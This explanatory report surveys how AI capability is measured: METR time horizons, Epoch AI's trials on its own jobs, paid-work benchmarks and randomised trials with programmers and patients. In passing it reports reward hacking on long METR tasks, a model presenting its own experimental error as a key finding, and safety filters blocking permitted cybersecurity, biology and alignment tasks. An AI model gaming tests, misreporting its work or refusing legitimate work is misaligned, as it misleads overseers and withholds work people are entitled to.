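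These figures are fairly consistent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling at that rate for seven months gives about 46 hours, close to a work week of about 40. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. To locate the 50% point, testers need many tasks that a model fails and many that it completes. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Opus 4.6's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. It quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos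 Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With so few hard tasks left, the result depends on analytical choices that mattered little before. METR (2026) examined several of these choices in March, using Opus 4.6 as the main example.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | About 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
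| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Correct for those errors and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, counting a model's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a two-minute task. Occasional failures on such tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length, but the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

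Leaving out public tasks mattered mainly because it removed RE-Bench, five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. METR favours the explanation that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the result. Its simple checks for contamination found no sign of memorised answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than recorded, because tasks whose lengths METR overestimated are more likely to be among the longest. METR's correction is an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

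METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon also doubles, and the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

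An alternative is to track the 80% horizon, which was still short enough to measure in the spring. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts it at a bit over an hour for the best public models in April. But the paper predicts that relatively niche tasks will increasingly dominate the figure, making it less informative about software engineering or AI research in general.

### Whether progress has accelerated

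In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of AI progress using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a particular date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted the curves to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the following six months and recorded the errors, then moved the date forward and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

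The ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the three measures best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the study supports a speed-up but does not establish the current rate. The two-line fit also depends on knowing about reasoning models, which did not exist at the start of 2024, so its success is better evidence that the pace changed than that forecasters could predict the next change.

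A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, which indicates no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused reinforcement learning on these conditions. If so, the speed-up was partly limited to the kinds of work developers trained models for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the study could easily have missed a change.

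Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on these two fields, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The study also can't isolate the cause of the acceleration, because developers introduced long reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months.

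The measures also differ in when progress accelerated and by how much. Epoch AI's analysis found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Such dates are imprecise when only a few record-setting models come out each year.

### Whether the scale creates the exponential

Another suspicion is that METR's exponential trend comes from how its tasks are spaced. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model completes every task up to some length and none longer. If each new generation completes one more task, the raw score rises by ten percentage points, but the time horizon doubles.

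Steady gains in raw score appear as exponential growth in hours, but the spacing of the task lengths doesn't force the gains to be steady. If the horizon started at 64 minutes and grew by one hour per generation, models would complete the 128-minute task after two generations, the 256-minute task after four and the 512-minute task only after eight, so new successes would become rarer. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

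The method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and allowing the curve relating difficulty to task length to bend. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Outside that range it was close to straight. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

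This could account for some of the acceleration. On the revised suite, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Most of that increase fell in the flat stretch, where a modest gain in ability produces a large gain in minutes. The flat stretch can't be the whole explanation, because the ECI also accelerated and it does not use human times. The flat stretch also doesn't boost the horizons of more recent models, which have grown from about an hour to about a week.

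Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside charts of how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially as new suites add longer tasks. METR accepts part of the criticism. In its March review, it calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model.

### Tasks that suit the models

METR's chart shows progress on software tasks, but some people read much more into it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it, often implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

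The choice of tasks makes that inference doubtful. METR wants self-contained tasks that software can score, so that models and people can be compared on equal terms. Developers want the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. The suite therefore favours work that models have had the best chance to learn, even if no developer has seen any of METR's tasks.

METR replies that it never claimed its time horizon applied to whole jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The professionals who set the times were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR's own experiments show that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

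METR also found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends are a reasonable defence of the original one, but the range of horizons makes it hard to justify quoting one horizon as a general measure of what AI can do.

*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that time horizons could vary widely even within software. Its guess is that, with enough computation and a suitable harness, models in April could often complete tasks that take the best human experts months, provided that progress was easy and cheap to check. For engineering tasks drawn at random from inside an AI company and weighted by value, its estimate is about five hours. These are one person's judgements rather than measurements, but a gap that large would mean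 that the mix of tasks affects the horizon far more than METR's choice of curve does.

Another problem with automatic scoring is that models sometimes pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR's reviewers look for such cases and correct the scores before publishing a time horizon, so the remaining error depends on how many they miss.

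### Indices that agree

The ECI and the time horizon use different methods, and both show rapid, accelerating progress. This agreement is evidence that they measure the same underlying ability (convergent validity), but the evidence is weaker when both measures could share a fault. For example, if developers train mainly on problems whose answers software can check, and both measures consist largely of such problems, both will rise faster than ability at other work.

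In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the ECI to compare rates of progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

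Epoch AI's public scores show a similar pattern. Anthropic's score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This check uses the same index, so any distortion in the scale would affect it too.

METR also based its judgement on other evidence, little of which is public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

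A better test of a shared bias is to include work that software can't score, which METR began doing in its November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results, and said much more work was needed.

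These results show that models are weaker at such tasks than at coding, at least on METR's examples, but not that they are improving more slowly, since a skill can start far behind and still advance at the same rate. To compare rates of improvement, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and have people grade the answers by the same standard each time.

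## Tests on real work graded by people

Software can check a repaired bug or a solved puzzle in seconds, but it can't reliably check whether a chart is clear or a research plan is worth following. To measure how well AI does that kind of work, researchers usually have people grade the results.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own jobs

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a method of picking tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise to measure AI's improvement. The models failed all of Ho's tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

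*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres, and planning research. Stewart explains that each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

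Epoch AI graded the results against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

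The requirements that an AI meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models proposed promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra's task was to test other models, but it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a manager who read only the report.

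Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but its chart was too crowded to read easily. An Epoch AI designer given the same task drew a simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or inferring a pattern from examples.

Hong tested six recent models in November, again with people grading the work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. No model met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved these problems.

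The verdict depends partly on the standard and partly on which tasks remain in the test. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is good enough for paid work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once AI can do them, a result of zero completed tasks applies only to the tasks that remain.

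Average scores can also rise for a long time before a model completes a whole task, just as a model can get much better at predicting tokens before it gets any long answer fully right. If a rubric had ten independent requirements, a model with an 82% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. A model may therefore start to complete whole tasks soon after a period in which it completed none.

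### What eleven tasks can support

The trial is good evidence that these models could not do these tasks to Epoch AI's satisfaction in one attempt, even though they score very highly on most benchmarks. It is weak evidence about other employers, because Epoch AI is a small research organisation with demanding standards for charts and writing. A company that needs only adequate internal reports might have accepted some of the work.

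The graders may also have been harsher or more lenient than an outsider would be. Epoch AI's staff are good judges of their work's quality because they know it best, but they also have a personal interest in whether AI can replace them.

Allowing only one attempt is stricter than ordinary office practice. A new employee who handed in the crowded chart would get feedback and fix it, much as Fable 5.2 fixed its website after Mollick's criticism. Allowing a second attempt would show how much of the gap a little feedback can close, but giving that feedback would take some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

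With only 11 tasks, a large difference between two models' average scores can be due to chance. If the gap between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a 17-point lead is a little over twice that. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is about 10.6 points, and chance could plausibly explain the lead. Tasks from the same area resemble each other, so 11 tasks in five areas provide less information than 11 unrelated ones.

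An earlier pair of models differed in the same direction, which is some further evidence that the gap is real. In late October, Stewart put GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the ECI and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 166, and after a change of statistical method gave a 99% probability that Astra was more capable. Yet the two models tied on Epoch AI's tasks. In November, the newer models tied on the ECI, and Anthropic's was well ahead on the tasks. Both times, Anthropic's model did better on the tasks than expected from its ECI score. OpenAI's models may be particularly good at the kinds of problems in the ECI, or Epoch AI's graders may like Claude's style.

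Either way, a buyer can't assume that two models with equal index scores will be equally useful.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several organisations have tried to build benchmarks that cover far more occupations than a single employer can. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
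| Made by | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Where they come from | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Freelancers had done them for clients on the platform Upwork | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them, then revised them to be harder for AI |
| Material supplied | Only what the task requires | Only what the task requires | Many irrelevant files as well |
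| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a person's | Experts compare the result with a person's | An AI model checks it against a rubric |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client, using the client's request and a price spreadsheet. A freelancer spent 60 hours on one Remote Labor Index project, making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. In APEX-Agents, a model might have to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder it works in also contains files on another client and on privacy laws from outside the European Union.

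The Remote Labor Index is arguably the most realistic of these tests, because a client once paid for each project, about $600 on average. But its makers chose only projects whose results graders could judge by looking or listening, so it mostly tests multimedia work such as design, animation and video editing. The freelancers who supplied their old projects also received only $41 per project on average, and Brand and Burnham point out that poorly motivated contributors may leave out some of the detail that made the original job difficult.

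Comparing two pieces of work is easier than marking one against an abstract standard, but the scores depend on how ties are counted. In February 2026, GDPval's graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the human expert's on 60% of tasks and called it a tie on 14%. For GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, the figures were 50% and 21%. The Pro model leads by 10 points if only wins count, and by 3 points (74% to 71%) if ties count as successes. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties as successes, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the expert's work.

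Neither method shows how bad the losing work was. A sales quote with a slightly clumsy layout and one with the wrong price both count as a loss. Graders might also respond to polish instead of usefulness. The Remote Labor Index tells them to take the view of a reasonable client, but a real client has to use the result and may discover faults that a grader would miss.

Using an AI model to grade is cheaper, and it seems defensible for APEX-Agents, where the rubric lists separate facts that the grader can check one at a time. It is riskier for judgements of overall quality, because Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval in which, as of February, Gemini 3 Pro compared the results of different models. That version can rank models, but it leaves out the human experts' work, so it can't show how often a model matches an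 expert.

### How fast the scores moved

These benchmarks came out within about 14 months of one another, and scores on some rose so fast that early results were soon misleading. The table also includes GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 48% at launch, September 2025 | 74%, February 2026 |
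| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% at launch | 4%, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 30%, February 2026 | 75.5%, later in 2026 |
| GDPx | 12% at launch, early November 2026 | 19.3%, late November 2026 |

APEX-Agents had the largest rise. Mercor's leaderboard page, *APEX Benchmarks*, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. The February score was less than a third, so an estimate of AI's ability at such tasks based on it would have been badly wrong within months. But the two scores may not be fully comparable, because Mercor has since moved to version 1.1 of the dataset.

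The harness may also have contributed. In February, Brand and Burnham suspected that the benchmark understated what models could do. Its harness gave the models 79 tools and left them to manage the list, though many only repackaged well-known software that the models could probably have used directly.

Contamination is another possibility, since all 480 of the original tasks were public, and its effect could be large. Mercor wrote 100 new questions for BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding obscure information on the web. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original benchmark but 63.2% on the extended version, while Sonnet 5.5 fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. Harder questions could also explain the drops, but they wouldn't easily explain why GPT-6 Sol lost about twice as many points as Sonnet 5.5.

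Scores changed least on the Remote Labor Index. Of the failures in its first results, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The test conditions were partly responsible. Models had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, on computers with little of the relevant software installed. Popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers used, so the models had to use less capable substitutes. In another harness, they had to generate video with a separate model, Veo 3, whose trouble rendering text affected their work.

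The testers later installed more software and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, which suggests that the models' weaknesses mattered more than the harness. That February score is poor evidence of how today's models would do on freelance projects, because models have since become better at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in about 40 minutes per task in simulations. Its predecessor scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

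GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). If each task were graded pass or fail, a score of 19.3% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Astra's lead over Fable could then easily be luck, but its lead over Opus's launch score probably isn't.

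Developers had little time to prepare for GDPx between its launch and these releases, so the improvement is better evidence of general progress than a rise over a full year would be. The short interval doesn't entirely rule out preparation. Kan and colleagues built the tasks with 14 specialised data companies, and they attribute much of the recent improvement in benchmarks to startups that make practice environments for reinforcement learning. If a company both writes test tasks and sells similar practice tasks to developers, their models could be well prepared for a test before it is published.

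Kan and colleagues' scoring method also affects the results. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, where by default only a completely correct answer gets credit. For a second leaderboard in late November, they switched to partial credit in those fields because the strict rule couldn't distinguish between the models.

Some models lost points because their developers' safety filters blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The second leaderboard leaves out those three fields, and Kan and colleagues think either version could be called correct. The choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A zero on a blocked task is accurate for a security company, which can't use a model that refuses the work, but it would mislead a regulator asking what the model could do without its filters.

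Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's tasks but trailed it on GDPx. The two tests cover different work, so both results could be right. Kan and colleagues consider GPT-6.2 Astra the stronger model on hard problems but bad at software engineering, and they find OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. They believe the models' reputation on social media reflects this unpleasantness more than any lack of intelligence. But for someone who works with a model all day, how pleasant it is to work with is part of its quality.

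### What a gradable task leaves out

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, even though the projects had adopted all of them, and METR's estimate of one half adjusts for this. The study used models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and gave them no chance to revise their code after a review, as a programmer normally could, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do. But someone who read the test scores as the share of bugs AI could fix unaided would have overestimated that share by about a factor of two.

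Software tests check that a program behaves correctly, but maintainers also care whether the next programmer will understand it and whether it fits the rest of the project. Task descriptions don't list all of these standards, and employees learn them from colleagues and from having work sent back. Epoch AI's designers have a similar unwritten sense of how much information is too much for one chart.

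GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out the work of finding and checking files, because they give the model everything it needs and little else. In an office, finding the right file and noticing that another one is out of date can take longer than the task itself. APEX-Agents deliberately includes duplicates and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic these are. A tidy set of files is more natural for freelance projects, because freelancers usually know little about the client's business.

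All three benchmarks also set the goal in a single message and grade a single reply. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. An experienced worker asks questions before starting and notices when a request conflicts with the company's policies or plans. A benchmark with fixed instructions can't test these skills. Benchmark makers also have a reason to avoid unclear tasks, because graders who disagree about the goal will disagree about the score.

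Fixed tasks can also become easier over time. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are written for a date that has passed. In one, the model must analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still ahead, but a model with web access can look up what happened.

The cost of checking matters to employers but doesn't appear in any of these scores. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, checking the AI's attempt takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *s*. If the checker catches every failure and then does the task from scratch, the expected human time is:

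c + (1 − s) × t

Using AI saves time only if *s* is greater than *c*/*t*. For a two-hour APEX-Agents task whose result takes 45 minutes to check, the success rate has to exceed 37.5%. At February's best score of 30%, using AI would have raised the expected time to about 2 hours 9 minutes. At 75.5%, the expected time would fall to about 1 hour 14 minutes. The higher score would turn a 9-minute loss into a saving of about 46 minutes, although each correct answer saves no more time than before.

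AI can save time even with a low success rate if its work is quick to check. If a client can judge a 29-hour animation project in one hour, the AI needs to succeed only 3.4% of the time for the client to break even on time, and a 4% success rate would save about ten minutes per attempt on average. The client would also have to pay for the failed attempts.

The formula is too pessimistic when a failed attempt is worth repairing, as is often the case with documents and code, and too optimistic when a checker misses errors. Astra's faulty experiment, for example, produced a plausible finding, and a reader would have had to investigate why a fifth of the runs came back empty to discover that it was wrong. An experienced researcher might do that, but someone who used AI because they lacked the expertise probably wouldn't.

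Brand and Burnham conclude that even saturated scores on these benchmarks would not imply that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Trials that measure workers' output are needed to determine whether this makes them more productive overall.

### Which work to test

GDPval's makers started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP), then picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. They used official data, including O\*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* calls O\*NET the standard tool for economists who track automation by breaking jobs into tasks.

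Kan and colleagues think this is the wrong way to choose. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the strongest models, and they point out that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. GDPx therefore includes chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan and colleagues make the same complaint about Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that tries to cover the whole economy, and they consider GDPval out of date because OpenAI designed its tasks before AI agents were in common use.

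The two approaches suit different purposes. A labour ministry that wants to know how many jobs AI could change needs tasks that resemble what the workforce does, including dull tasks that a cheap model handles well. An investor or developer who wants to know whether the strongest models are still improving learns little from those tasks. But the selection for GDPx depends on a forecast of where AI will matter most, which the benchmark can't test. If AI transformed insurance, for example, GDPx scores would not show it.

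GDPval also represents GDP less closely than its name suggests. Each occupation has 30 tasks, so each counts for about 2.3% of the score, whether it employs thousands of people or millions. An average score of 74% therefore doesn't correspond to 74% of the work's economic value. Brand and Burnham likewise observe that there is far more remote work than the Remote Labor Index covers.

Choosing tasks for their difficulty affects the score more than either approach to choosing industries. Mercor's experts revised their tasks to make them harder for AI. Kan and colleagues wanted problems in fields such as finance that leading models would solve less than 20% of the time, and had specialists make sure the problems were hard for good reasons, not because of unfair instructions. A launch score of 12% is largely a result of choosing hard tasks. It leaves plenty of room to compare future models, but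 it doesn't mean AI can do only 12% of the valuable work in those fields.

To estimate what share of a job AI can do, testers need a list of the job's tasks. Epoch AI has drafted one for research at leading AI companies, with more than 60 tasks in six categories, and has rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are judgements and that the list may have gaps. But testers could draw tasks from such a list at random and weight them by the time people spend on each, which none of these benchmarks does.

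## Randomised trials and records of AI in use

A graded task shows whether a model can produce a piece of work, but an employer also needs to know what changes when staff can use the model. The best evidence on that comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets a tool, or which tasks it can be used for. With enough people or tasks, the groups differ on average only in the tool, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the tool. Trials are slow and small, and their results soon go out of date. Records of AI in use, such as published proofs, company data and employment figures, cover much more, but they don't show what would have happened without AI.

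### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial of AI in programming between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

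The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown is only just distinguishable from zero, but the interval clearly excludes the saving the programmers thought they had made.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet access to it did not save these programmers time. The two results are compatible because the time horizon compares a model with professionals who are new to a project, while the programmers in the trial knew their projects well. Their work also had to meet their projects' own standards, which automatic tests don't check.

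METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI made the returning programmers 18% faster, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. It estimated that AI made the new programmers 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

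METR considers these numbers unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, saving 15 of the 100 hours. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will show no time saved. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the remaining tasks, but they no longer represent the programmer's work.

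METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people who would otherwise have accepted working without AI. Timing tasks became harder because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

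*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, finds an overall speed-up of 6% in the data, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and programmers. Giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and programmers that the trial probably missed raises the overall figure to about 20%. The analyst chose values that lean towards a high speed-up, so 20% is closer to an upper estimate of the speed-up on similar tasks after adjusting for selection.

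The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding from the trial large open-ended tasks and tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The participant also warns that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

METR is considering several new designs. Researchers could set the tasks themselves so that people can't withhold any, but the tasks would then no longer be the programmers' own. They could instead assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would put off even more of the people who rely on AI, and it would need many more participants to detect the same effect. Surveys avoid these problems, but the first trial showed that self-reports can be far from the truth. In its report on a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) calls surveys flawed,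 mainly because people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately, but a useful complement to other evidence.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Programmers are experts who can judge a model's work. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a trial with users who lacked the expertise to do so. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of imaginary patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

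When given the whole description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, while the control group did better, at a little under half. People with and without a model were about equally good at deciding what to do next.

The researchers also searched the conversations, which shows where the correct answers got lost.

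| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the answers were lost because the model lacked the necessary facts or misread what it was told. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important details out of their first message, and the details came up later in only seven of those. Roughly another third of the answers were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, only 34% of which were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Of two people who described the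 symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these failures, a rare direct test of predictive validity. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases they scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients did not help much either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from those that people did well on.

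The trial used only ten scenarios per model, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between exam scores and results with users. It also compared scenarios rather than generations of models, so it can't show whether a much better model would help people more. All three models date from 2024, and the participants acted out someone else's symptoms. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, and they leave open whether progress since then has narrowed the gap or only raised the scores of models working alone.

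Much of the gap arises because the exam doesn't test the ability to interview patients. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter. A model that asked the right questions and then gave one clear recommendation could avoid both losses in the table. Developers could train a model to do that, but the improvement wouldn't show up in its MedQA score.

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that the learning site Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with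 and without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, but pupils seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. The trials differed in their pupils and tutors, so comparing them can't show why the results differed. They also provide no simple rule for predicting how much pupils will learn from a model based on its knowledge of a subject.

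### Open problems in mathematics

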